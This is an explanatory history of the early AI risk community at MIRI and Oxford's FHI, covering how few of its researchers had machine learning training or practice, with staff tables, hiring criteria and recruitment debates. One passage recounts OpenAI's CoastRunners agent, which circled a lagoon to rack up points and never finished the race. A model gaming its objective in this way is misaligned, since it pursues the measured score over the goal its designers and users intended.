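# The training of early AI risk researchers and their shortage of machine learning practitioners

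## The early AI risk community and why its training is discussed

Until about 2017, very few people researched catastrophic danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The AI risk community, meaning those who worked on the danger or wrote about it regularly in those years, came mostly from mathematics, philosophy, software and physics. Few had practical experience of machine learning (ML), which is building software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most of their work was theoretical, consisting of conceptual papers and proofs about idealised reasoners.

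Meanwhile deep learning, machine learning with many-layered neural networks, was becoming the dominant approach in AI. This raised the awkward question of why the people most worried about advanced AI had so little to do with the technique that was bringing it closer. The answer affects how much weight their early work deserves. If they proved theorems because that was what they knew how to do, their choice of method is weak evidence that the problem called for theorems. It would be stronger evidence if they chose the method on its merits, even to a reader who thinks they chose wrongly.

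### The organisations

The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now in Berkeley, California. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem. MIRI's early name for a solution was Friendly AI, a very capable AI that reliably acts for human good. Over the following decade, much of the institute's effort went into Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, which led to the community blog LessWrong, and into an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In April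 2013 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would cut back on outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes a mixture of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists who at first worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main topic around 2011, after the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg recalls that some early appointments had to satisfy outside faculty members, who expected output that other academics would understand. FHI closed in April 2024. A related institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential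 Risk, had started in 2012.

As late as 2014, MIRI and FHI did nearly all the work on AI risk. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their joint spending that year at $1.75 million, and MIRI (2014) guessed that perhaps fewer than five people in the world did full-time research on Friendly AI.

The number of organisations then grew quickly. The Future of Life Institute started in the spring of 2014, brought AI academics and risk researchers together in Puerto Rico the following January, and gave grants to university groups. AI Impacts, which studies how and when AI might advance, also dates from 2014. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, opened in December 2015. Three research centres followed in 2016. They were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and two centres with ties to FHI, the Leverhulme Centre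 for the Future of Intelligence and the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Google DeepMind, an AI company founded in 2010, was adding safety researchers by the end of that year. AI Impacts estimates that more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme in 2016 and that spending was perhaps $6.6 million, though the estimates for companies are very rough. Some of the growth came from existing researchers changing employers, since several key researchers left the non-profits and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost much more to employ.

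### Two kinds of working day

To train a model, an ML researcher writes a program with many adjustable values, picks a measure of success, and runs an automatic procedure that changes the values until the program scores well. The researcher then has to find out what the program has learned, which may not be what anyone intended.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for getting round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than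 human players. The researchers had assumed that the score would be a good proxy for winning the race, and they discovered their mistake by running the system and watching it.

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) recounts an attempt to rebuild a published method from OpenAI and DeepMind for training an agent on human feedback. Rahtz planned to spend three months of spare time on it, but the work took about eight. Getting the program to run properly in a supposedly simple test environment took four times as long as writing it. One fault, in the scaling of rewards and image data, stayed hidden for a couple of months because the accuracy figure that should have exposed it looked fine throughout. Runs could last ten hours, so a wrong guess meant losing a day, and Rahtz gradually learned to think longer, run less and write everything down. Near the end,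 settings that had seemed reliable turned out to succeed in only one run out of three. Reinforcement learning is unusually hard to get working, and other kinds of ML are easier for beginners. Still, knowing what to suspect when a learned system misbehaves and the code looks right comes mostly from practice.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, requires almost none of this. The researcher takes a puzzle about such an agent, looks for a formal definition that captures it, and tries to prove something. Computing power hardly matters, and MIRI's researchers commonly assumed that their imagined agents had an unlimited amount, hoping to learn which questions to ask. The open problems MIRI listed in 2014 included how an AI could keep its original goals while rewriting its own code, and how to ensure that advanced AIs would cooperate with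 each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) addresses part of the cooperation problem, the case where the players are programs that can read each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a trivial difference in the code ends the cooperation. If two programs each simulate the other, neither simulation ever finishes. The paper analyses a program named FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

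When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that both cooperate. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does, and write □A for "A has a proof". FairBot's design gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each half, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and A ∧ B follows by Löb's theorem. The argument works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. No opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, provided that the formal system proves only truths. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could safely gain by defecting. A more elaborate program, PrudentBot,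 fixes this flaw.

Two of the paper's authors wrote software to check the results, so the contrast is not about the ability to program. But the work involved no systems that learned from data. A person could be fluent in provability logic without knowing how to diagnose a stalled training run.

### Deep learning's rise beside the community's output

With MIRI's dates from Timelines, the two histories line up like this.

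| Year | Deep learning | AI risk community |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto wins the leading image recognition contest with AlexNet, a deep neural network | MIRI holds its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection (November) |
| 2013 | Hinton joins Google and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, joins Facebook | MIRI turns to Friendly AI mathematics (April) and holds five more of the logic workshops |
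| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | The FairBot paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appear; MIRI opens an online forum for agent foundations |
| 2015 | A network more than 100 layers deep wins the image recognition contest | MIRI runs six introductory workshops, on decision theory, uncertainty about mathematical facts, and how an agent can trust a smarter successor |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players (March) | ML researchers publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June); MIRI announces an ML research agenda (July) and publishes "Logical Induction", a theoretical paper (September) |

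In 2012, it was not obvious that deep learning would become central to AI research. A researcher who took Hinton's online course that winter and began a master's in deep learning at Montreal in 2013 recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that the subject was still on the fringe, with only a handful of research groups. Choosing mathematics in April 2013 meant passing over a promising minority approach, but by the time AlphaGo won, it meant working outside mainstream AI research. AI Impacts describes MIRI's 2014 agenda as placing little emphasis on deep learning. The persistence of that low emphasis through 2015 and into 2016 most needs explaining.

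### Three grades of competence

Whether the early researchers "knew machine learning" (ML) depends on the standard used. The least demanding is being able to read a paper on a new method and understand what it does and why it might work. A good mathematician can probably reach that point in months. ML training means degree-level study of machine learning, whether or not the person went on to practise it. An ML practitioner has built and tested learned models in research or paid work.

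The gaps between these are wide. Rahtz, in effect, spent eight months getting from following one paper to making its method run. A place on a degree course did not by itself provide that practical skill. The Montreal student of *Diary of a Doomer* was still learning basic programming on entering one of the best deep learning groups in the world. The date of the training matters too. The same student had encountered machine learning as an undergraduate a few years earlier and found it "glorified statistics", little of which seemed to lead to human-like intelligence.

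People can also reach one grade without having reached the one before. A programmer, for example, can become a practitioner on the job without taking a degree in the subject. Even "practitioner" covers more than one ability. By the same account, Rahtz came out of the project a much better ML engineer but not much better at ML research, where the hard part is finding ideas worth testing. In 2014, probably far more people at MIRI and FHI could follow a deep learning paper than had trained a network for a living. Two writers can therefore agree about each person's abilities and still disagree about how competent the community was.

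### Three explanations and their causal arrows

One explanation for the theoretical research is that people used the skills they had. Another is that the community's shared view of the AI problem, and of what a solution would look like, came first and determined which skills it sought. A third is that the community could not recruit ML researchers, so people with other training did the work.

These are claims about what caused what. They involve the framing, the skill mix (how training and practical experience were distributed among the researchers), the research style (proofs and concepts, or experiments with working systems), and the supply of willing ML researchers outside. The possible arrows are:

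- **Framing → skills → style.** MIRI concludes that Friendly AI is at bottom a mathematical problem and looks for mathematicians, who then write proofs.
- **Skills → style.** Whoever happens to be there does what they are good at, whatever they believe about the problem.
- **Skills → framing.** People who think in proofs come to see the problem as one that proofs would solve, perhaps without noticing.
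- **Outside supply → skills.** Few ML researchers will join, so the skill mix tilts towards theory whether or not anyone wanted it to.

The way a problem is framed and the skills of the people working on it can influence each other. For example, a founder who likes logic may see the problem as a logical one and attract people who also like logic, and their results then make the problem look even more logical. In that case there may be no good answer to which came first, though one can still ask how much each influenced the other.

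All of these causal explanations are consistent with theorists having produced theory, so that fact cannot help to choose between them. Less typical cases are more informative. A researcher with ML training who joined and did mathematics anyway is evidence against the view that researchers' skills determined their style of work. An ML researcher who declined an offer is evidence of short supply, but one whom nobody approached may show only what the community was looking for.

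## What the early researchers had studied

Nobody appears to have published a census of the early AI risk researchers' education. AI Impacts counted money and posts, not degrees, and LessWrong surveys cover the blog's readers, most of whom never worked in the field. The remaining evidence is scattered across team pages, CVs, hiring notices and speaker biographies, but the field was so small that a short list of names covers a good part of it.

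### The size of the field, 2014 to 2016

At the start of 2015, MIRI's three researchers were Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein and Soares had been there for less than a year. According to the hiring notice in *One medical expansion of MIRI* (2014), Fallenstein had attended four of MIRI's workshops, and Soares had worked through much of MIRI's course list in time for a workshop in December 2013. Four more people joined during 2015, according to Malo (2016), a review by MIRI's Malo Bourgon. Patrick LaVictoire arrived in March, Jessica Taylor in August, Andrew Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December. Soares gave up research to lead the institute, so the team grew from three to six.

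At the end of 2016, AI Impacts counted seven research fellows at MIRI, still the largest research group in the field. The six recruits from 2014 and 2015 plus Soares would make seven. MIRI (2016) listed the same six in a public question session that October and mentioned two more who had signed on but not yet joined. It hoped to have 13 to 17 researchers in the medium term.

DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had arrived at the end of the year. AI Impacts estimates only 0.5 to 1.5 for OpenAI and Google Brain, which was then Google's deep learning group. The company figures are based on anecdotal information about hiring. If the figures are accurate and the range for OpenAI and Google Brain applies to each separately, the four largest groups had between 11 and 14 people working on technical safety. This total excludes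 university researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute and researchers at FHI, where most of the work in 2014 was on long-term strategy.

Some later figures are much higher but unreliable. A model of the field's growth published online in 2025 gives about 50 full-time researchers for 2015. It applies each organisation's current headcount to every year since the organisation's founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started, although DeepMind had only three or four at the end of 2016. The model's creator accepted that the 2015 figure was too high after a reader who had been around at the time recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. That is one person's memory, but it is much closer to the counts from 2016.

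### Thirteen researchers at MIRI and Oxford

The table below lists people who held a paid research post at MIRI or FHI for at least a year before January 2017 and worked at least partly on AI risk there. The first seven worked at MIRI and seem to be all of its research fellows at the end of 2016. The other six were among FHI's staff at Oxford. "No record" means the person's public biographies mention no ML.

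| Person | Degrees and fields | ML training | ML practice | Earlier job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None listed | No record | No record | None listed |
| Benya Fallenstein | Bachelor's in mathematics (Vienna) | No record | No record | None listed |
| Nate Soares | BSc in computer science and economics (George Washington) | No record | No record | Software engineer at Google |
| Patrick LaVictoire | PhD in mathematics (Berkeley) | No record | Yes | Applied ML and data science at Quixey |
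| Jessica Taylor | Master's in computer science (Stanford) | Yes | No record | None listed |
| Andrew Critch | PhD in mathematics (Berkeley) | Yes | No record | Algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street |
| Scott Garrabrant | PhD in mathematics (UCLA) | No record | No record | None listed |
| Nick Bostrom | BA in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI (Gothenburg); MA in philosophy and physics (Stockholm); MSc thesis in computational neuroscience (King's College London); PhD in philosophy (LSE) | Borderline, counted as no | No record | Philosophy lecturer at Yale |
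| Stuart Armstrong | DPhil in geometry (Oxford) | No record | Borderline, counted as no | Computational biochemistry |
| Anders Sandberg | Master's and doctoral theses on neural networks (Stockholm) | Borderline, counted as yes | Borderline, counted as yes | None listed |
| Toby Ord | BSc and BA (Melbourne); BPhil and DPhil in philosophy (Oxford) | No record | No record | None listed |
| Daniel Dewey | Computer science and philosophy (Carnegie Mellon) | No record | No record | Intel Research; software engineer at Google |
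| Owain Evans | BA in philosophy and mathematics (Columbia); PhD in philosophy (MIT) | Yes | Yes | Research assistant, MIT Probabilistic Computing Project |

Four of MIRI's seven researchers had their highest degree in mathematics. Most of the details come from MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), which introduced that year's recruits to donors, and from MIRI's *Our Team*. The team page gives no degree for Yudkowsky and describes him as a decision theorist. The source for Soares's degree is weaker, since *Nate Soares*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, is a copy of an encyclopaedia article. According to the same article, he built software for the US National Defense University and worked at Microsoft before Google.

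Mihály Bárász, whom MIRI announced as a recruit in 2015, does not qualify. He was a former Google engineer with a master's degree in mathematics and lead author on the FairBot paper. He was due to start that autumn but deferred, and in October 2016 he was one of two recruits who had still not joined.

More of the Oxford researchers had studied philosophy, and more had changed subject. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists degrees or theses in half a dozen fields, including physics, which appears nowhere else in the table. Armstrong moved from geometry to computational biochemistry and then to AI risk. The University of Oxford gives Ord's degrees and their dates, and The Conversation's *Toby Ord* describes a background that "combines theoretical computer science with analytic philosophy". Ord fits the inclusion rule least well, because AI was only one of several technologies he studied. TEDxVienna's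 biography of Dewey places him on an Oxford programme that Bostrom directed from 2011 to 2014.

After its fundraiser in the summer of 2015, MIRI also paid part-time research associates, most of them based at other institutions. They too came mainly from mathematics and logic, so adding them to the table would not obviously change the mix of backgrounds it shows. Vanessa Kosoy had a mathematics degree from Tel Aviv and worked as an algorithm engineer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had studied mathematics at Chicago and went on to Berkeley's doctoral programme in logic. Abram Demski was an exception, as he was doing a computer science PhD on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole thinking system.

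### Counting by training and by practice

Four of the thirteen (31 per cent) had ML training: Taylor, Critch, Evans and Sandberg. Three (23 per cent) had ML practice: LaVictoire, Evans and Sandberg.

Counting the researchers who had worked in ML, instead of those who had studied it, changes the names more than the total. Only Evans and Sandberg are on both lists. At MIRI, Taylor and Critch are on the list for study, and LaVictoire is on the list for work. Taylor had studied ML and probabilistic programming at Stanford, but MIRI mentioned no earlier job. LaVictoire's doctorate was in mathematics, and MIRI described his ML background as industry experience. He is the only person at MIRI known to have worked in ML professionally, and a history based only on degrees would miss him.

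Evans is the clearest case of someone trained in both philosophy and machine learning. *Curriculum Vitae* (Evans, 2020) lists two supervisors for the philosophy PhD, a philosopher of science and the ML researcher Vikash Mansinghka. From 2013 to 2015, while finishing the doctorate, Evans was a research assistant at MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project. In probabilistic programming, a researcher writes a program that describes how data could have arisen, and software works backwards from the actual data to the likely causes. Evans taught a tutorial on the subject in 2014 and introduced Venture, a probabilistic programming language, to ML groups at Oxford and Cambridge. By the end of 2016, Evans had co-written several papers on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, including one at AAAI, a leading AI conference. Because the doctorate is in philosophy, however, a count by degree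 subject would group Evans with Ord.

At the start of 2015, none of MIRI's three researchers had any recorded ML background. LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch all arrived between March and September. By December, when Garrabrant joined, three members of a six-person team had either studied ML or worked in it. Judging by the biographies, it is fair to say that MIRI had nobody who knew machine learning in 2014, but not in 2016. If people simply do the work they trained for, MIRI's research should have moved towards experiments once these three had settled in.

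Sandberg was the only one of the six at Oxford with recorded ML experience until Evans came in 2015. This shortage mattered much less than the absence of ML people at MIRI, which was trying to solve a technical problem in AI. Someone writing about the strategic consequences of AI has little need to train a network, and AI Impacts describes FHI's technical work in 2014 as limited.

### The borderline cases

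These counts depend on decisions about neighbouring fields. The hardest to classify is computational neuroscience, which builds mathematical models of how brains process information. Sandberg's *Anders Work Page* lists a 1997 master's thesis on recognising gestures with neural networks and a 2003 doctoral thesis on neural network models of memory. The doctoral thesis used attractor networks, in which simple units pass signals to one another until their activity settles into a stable pattern. Each memory is one of these patterns, so a partial cue can bring back the whole memory.

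A network has limited storage, so it can forget catastrophically if it keeps learning new patterns without losing old ones. *A Bayesian attractor network with incremental learning* (Sandberg, Lansner and colleagues, 2002) describes a learning rule that avoids this by letting new memories gradually overwrite old ones. The work meets the definition of ML practice because the network gets its behaviour from data and the researchers tested it.

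Still, its purpose was to explain memory, and its methods were quite different from those of modern deep learning. It also ended nine years before AlexNet. The gesture thesis is enough to count Sandberg, since recognising gestures is an ordinary ML task. But a count of the people at FHI who could have joined a deep learning team in 2015 should probably exclude him.

The evidence that Bostrom had ML training is weaker. His master's thesis was also in computational neuroscience, and in 2000 he published a short piece on how the brain might store complex representations in long-term memory. AI was one of four subjects in his first degree, which he finished in 1994. Neither qualification establishes that he was trained in ML, because AI courses of that time could consist largely of logic and search, with little about learning, and a neuroscience thesis can be pure mathematics. Counting him would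 raise the number with ML training from four to five.

**Theoretical computer science** uses proofs to establish what computers can do in principle and how much time or memory a problem requires. One branch, learning theory, studies how much data a program needs before its predictions become reliable, so a theorist can know a good deal about ML without having trained a model. Nothing in Ord's or Garrabrant's biography suggests that either studied learning theory. Garrabrant's doctorate applied theoretical computer science to enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. This training is much closer to agent foundations work than to the work of a deep learning laboratory.

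**Statistics** overlaps with ML so much that a recent statistics degree would usually count as ML training, but nobody in the table has one. The closest is Critch, whose doctorate applied algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to ML models. In many statistical models, the probabilities are polynomials in the model's adjustable values, so the set of probability distributions the model can express is a geometric shape. A mathematician can prove things about that shape without any data. Critch counts as trained in ML because the doctorate was about ML models, but the thesis topic isn't evidence of ML practice.

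**Software engineering** is the easiest background to misread, because Google appears so often in these biographies. Soares and Dewey both wrote software there, but neither biography says that the software learned from data. Dewey had also done research at Intel, on an unstated subject. MIRI (2017) announced the hiring of Sam Eisenstat, who had worked at Google on the automatic construction of deep learning models. He had also studied pure mathematics and done research in logic, like a typical MIRI recruit. He joined too late for the table, but his case shows that a job at Google or a background in mathematics is weak evidence of how much ML experience a person has.

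It is also unclear whether two other jobs involved machine learning. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stuart Armstrong* includes fast screening of molecules among Armstrong's past research interests, and Singularity Weblog's *Stuart Armstrong* credits him with several new ways of quickly comparing potential drug molecules by computer. Such methods may learn from examples or follow rules that a chemist wrote. Critch's algorithmic trading may or may not have involved fitting models to market data.

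The count depends on these decisions. A narrow count excludes Sandberg. A broad count includes any study of AI or computer science as training, which adds Bostrom, Soares, Dewey and Ord. It also includes the technical jobs of Soares, Dewey, Armstrong and Critch as practice.

| Count | ML training | ML practice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 of 13 (23%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| As defined | 4 of 13 (31%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
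| Broad | 8 of 13 (62%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

The share of early researchers counted as having a machine learning (ML) background depends far more on how neighbouring fields are classified than on whether the count uses training or practice. The broad count is too generous, though, because it treats a software job as ML experience without evidence that the person trained a model, and the distinction between software and ML work is central here.

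None of the thirteen biographies mentions deep learning. Taylor and Evans knew probabilistic programming, Critch knew the geometry of models, and Sandberg had worked on an older kind of neural network. LaVictoire's work at Quixey might have involved deep learning, but MIRI described it only as applied machine learning and data science. MIRI and FHI did gain machine learning experience in 2015, but it came largely from outside deep learning, which was then becoming the dominant approach to AI.

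Short biographies leave things out, so Fallenstein or Garrabrant could have taken an ML course that theirs don't mention. Such an omission is less likely for the people MIRI hired in 2015, because the announcement was part of a fundraising drive and mentioned ML for three of them. MIRI had good reason to mention any ML training Garrabrant had. For the older members of both groups, the lack of a record is weaker evidence that they hadn't studied ML.

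The larger gap is that the table omits researchers outside the two institutes, whether independent, at a company or at another university. They include Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Steve Omohundro, Shane Legg and Roman Yampolskiy, so the table probably understates the community's knowledge of ML. Steinhardt, for example, was a computer science PhD student at Stanford in March 2015, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) consulted him, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei together for an investigation of machine learning. Amodei was then a research scientist at Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley.

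If all five had both training and practice, 50 per cent of the group of eighteen would have had training and 44 per cent practice. If none had either, the shares would be 22 and 17 per cent. The true figures are probably nearer the top of these ranges. The shortage of ML people was therefore worse at MIRI and FHI, which did almost all the work in 2014, than among the people around them.

### What Oxford advertised for

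*Announcement*, published on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, invited applications for four research positions at FHI, with a deadline of 6 January 2016. Only one of the positions called for any knowledge of ML.

That post was for a fellow in technical AI safety, who would improve on existing proposals for the "control problem" of keeping a very capable AI under human control. Applicants needed a technical background in a field such as computer science, mathematics or statistics, a solid understanding of current research in universities and industry, including developments in ML, and knowledge of the main groups. FHI encouraged people with a "very strong machine learning or mathematics background" to apply even if they had never worked on AI safety, provided they were willing to switch to it.

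The other three advertisements listed different backgrounds. The one for AI policy suggested economics, political science, social science or risk analysis. For AI strategy, FHI wanted outstanding analytical ability and a background in science, technology or philosophy, but left the exact discipline open. The last post, on decisions under uncertainty about catastrophic threats, was for "a strong generalist" who could combine philosophy, mathematics and economics.

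By the winter of 2015–16, FHI was openly inviting ML researchers to change fields and was prepared to let them learn about safety on the job. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it saw no use for them. However, a single post from that winter does not show what FHI had wanted in 2011 or 2012, when it made its first technical appointments. The post also did not require practical ML experience, so a mathematician who followed the ML literature closely but had never trained a model could have met every stated requirement.

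## The people MIRI set out to hire, 2000 to 2015

In about 2003, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, began publicly describing the kind of researcher it wanted. Over the next twelve years, its ideal recruit changed from a brilliant programmer to a brilliant mathematician. Knowledge of machine learning was never one of its main criteria, and most of its recruiting documents do not mention it.

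### A programming team for a seed AI

The first hiring description was Yudkowsky's web page "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer". A seed AI can improve its own design, so a modest first version might grow into something very capable. Yudkowsky planned to assemble a team to write that first version, and the page described what its members would need.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes long passages of Yudkowsky's page about the programmers he wanted in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017). Yudkowsky wanted programming ability above all, along with experience and a record of steady output. Good hackers could do the jobs that did not involve the deep problems of AI, but he warned that competition for these few "slots for nongeniuses" would be fierce. Some knowledge of cognitive science would also help. The team would probably write in Java, a language common in business software, after an earlier attempt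 to create a special language called Flare. Yudkowsky was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but he would not permanently disqualify anyone for having one. He said he had written much of the page to scare people away.

Yudkowsky seems to have distrusted academic AI as a whole, so the remark about doctorates may not show hostility to ML in particular. In 2003, a student could earn an AI doctorate without doing any ML.

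Kaufman heard about the seed AI page from an ML researcher. Many of the ML researchers he talked to in 2017 did not know that anyone was trying to reduce the risk from superintelligence. Others associated the subject with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI. One of them had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything connected with him, and said the page was clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman had at first taken it for a parody. He asked Yudkowsky whether he would now retract the page or saw it as a scientist sees a dated paper. After skimming it, Yudkowsky said he saw it as a dated paper.

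One person's reaction fourteen years later is weak evidence of how ML researchers would have reacted to the page in 2003, when probably few of them had seen it. But it shows that the page could still reduce goodwill toward MIRI in the field long after its author had moved on.

### From programmers to mathematicians

By the end of 2009 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about programming and thought that AI was "not a coding problem". Anna Salamon, who ran the institute's programme for visiting volunteers, had posted *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. When readers in the comments made fun of the old plan to use Java, Yudkowsky explained that he had once expected a much larger program and had wanted a fast, thoroughly tested language for it. He also admitted that the old page needed updating, and told applicants who wrote to him that mentioning the International Mathematical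 Olympiad (IMO) would help get his attention.

The IMO is an annual contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six, who have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, and about half of them win a medal. The problems require little knowledge beyond school mathematics, but the contestants have to write proofs, and each proof usually depends on an ingenious idea.

Salamon's own criteria were much broader. She asked for people who got things done, tried to be rational and cared about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Her fourteen optional traits included legal training, extraversion and "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy". She also wanted people who could build software for "non-AI" projects. Her example was a web application for forecasting, so she may just have been describing the work she needed done. But she described the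 visitors' research as decision theory and other "non-dangerous" parts of the foundations of AI, which suggests that the institute considered some AI work too risky to give them. When an eighteen-year-old asked what to study, Salamon suggested working on rationality and learning mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy.

The next call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), invited people with "a tendency to win math competitions", high analytic intelligence, or a background in AI, probability or one of several other subjects. Knowledge of AI was only one of several ways to qualify, and none of the institute's later notices up to 2015 gave it more weight. The call also did not distinguish people who had built AI systems from people who had only thought about them.

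### The criteria of June 2012

Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, published two posts on LessWrong in June 2012 about how money could reduce AI risk. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, he said the reason to recruit in mathematics and computer science was that much of the work on Friendly AI required new mathematics. He wanted young people because he thought them more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and better at inventing mathematics.

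Some readers questioned the last of these claims. One quoted a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which reported that mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of the maximum, although the average quality of their contributions did not change with age. The same reader then remembered citing other studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive. Another asked if the institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, and Muehlhauser said it obviously would not.

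In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* he listed the main qualities that members of a team would need:

- high intelligence, and especially skill in mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because they would have to create a lot of new mathematics;
- trustworthiness, because most of the work would be on AI architectures, the overall designs of AI systems, which less careful people could misuse;
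- altruism, since the fate of humanity might be in their hands;
- hard work and determination;
- deep commitment to reducing AI risk, so that hedge funds or Google could not hire them away with what they knew;
- unusual rationality, partly to avoid philosophical confusion and partly to help the group hold together.

He expected the team to spend most of its time on AI architectures but did not ask for experience designing or building AI systems.

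Muehlhauser thought that the number of people on Earth who qualified might be "very close to 0", especially because of the commitment he required. The institute would therefore have to create what he called "superhero mathematicians". Mathematical ability seemed to him even harder to change than the other qualities, so his rough plan began there:

1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Train them in AI risk and rationality.
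3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

The order matters because someone who already worried about AI risk and had trained neural networks for years, but was only good at mathematics, would have been ruled out at the first step. Muehlhauser also did not include AI among the subjects he planned to teach.

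### A camp, a contest and a Harry Potter novel

Muehlhauser said that one of the institute's best recruiting tools was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. According to Muehlhauser, a surprising proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. He planned to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them in leading departments. Another plan was to mail promising students *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection from Oxford University Press. One reader warned that unsolicited books would look like spam and make the institute seem cranky.

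A summer programme called SPARC taught rationality to secondary-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It was to run for a week that August and cost roughly $30,000. The organisers left AI risk out of the classes but hoped that students would become interested in doing good efficiently, which might later lead some of them to AI risk. They relied heavily on contest results to select students and wrote directly to those they wanted. A reader pointed out that established mathematics camps had good teachers and more money, and suggested recruiting those camps' students a few years later. A defender of SPARC answered that the other camps did not teach the same things or put students in touch with the institute.

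With more money, Muehlhauser would have sponsored the IMO and TopCoder High School, a programming contest. He also wanted to build a network of mathematically able people who already worried about the risk, so that a promising student would always have someone to talk to next. A written list of open problems might attract even those who did not think the risk was important.

Nearly all of this was aimed at people who had not yet specialised. The novel probably reached some ML students through computer science departments, but Muehlhauser proposed no activities at ML conferences or in ML research groups.

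### What readers objected to

Readers of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* objected most to recruiting from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One, who had won a medal in another international science olympiad, remembered the questions as quite easy. This reader saw no sign that medallists were especially altruistic or determined, and calculated that the IMO would supply fewer than 500 candidates a year. Others argued that contest training prepares people for artificial problems, while research takes years of a different kind of training. Someone quoted a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who compared such contests to spelling bees, whose winners need not become good writers. In a comment on the 2010 call for fellows, a teacher had complained that students who were good at contests and little else often attempted only problems they were confident of solving.

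Muehlhauser replied that he had written "medal-winning level" and was not demanding a medal. The institute knew of no better predictors of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam (a contest for North American undergraduates) and a perfect score at an early age on the math section of the SAT, a US university entrance test. One reader suggested original research. Another pointed out that few young people have done any, and that when they have, a supervisor has often chosen the problem and guided them through it.

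Some readers suspected that the criterion came from Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist who was then one of the institute's research associates. The institute's side replied that "we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul". Christiano, who called himself a very marginal medallist, defended contests as an early sign of general intelligence. He said they missed most comparably clever people, but that almost nothing else produced so few false positives before research careers began. He was more critical of the wording, and thought people used the phrase partly because it was imprecise and partly because it reflected well on the existing state of affairs.

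Christiano's defence works for choosing summer camp students but is much weaker for choosing a research team because, as one reader pointed out, talented teenagers would need another five to ten years before they could do basic research. The reply was that the institute could use those years to interest them in rationality and existential risk. On that timetable, teenagers recruited in 2012 would have been ready between 2017 and 2022.

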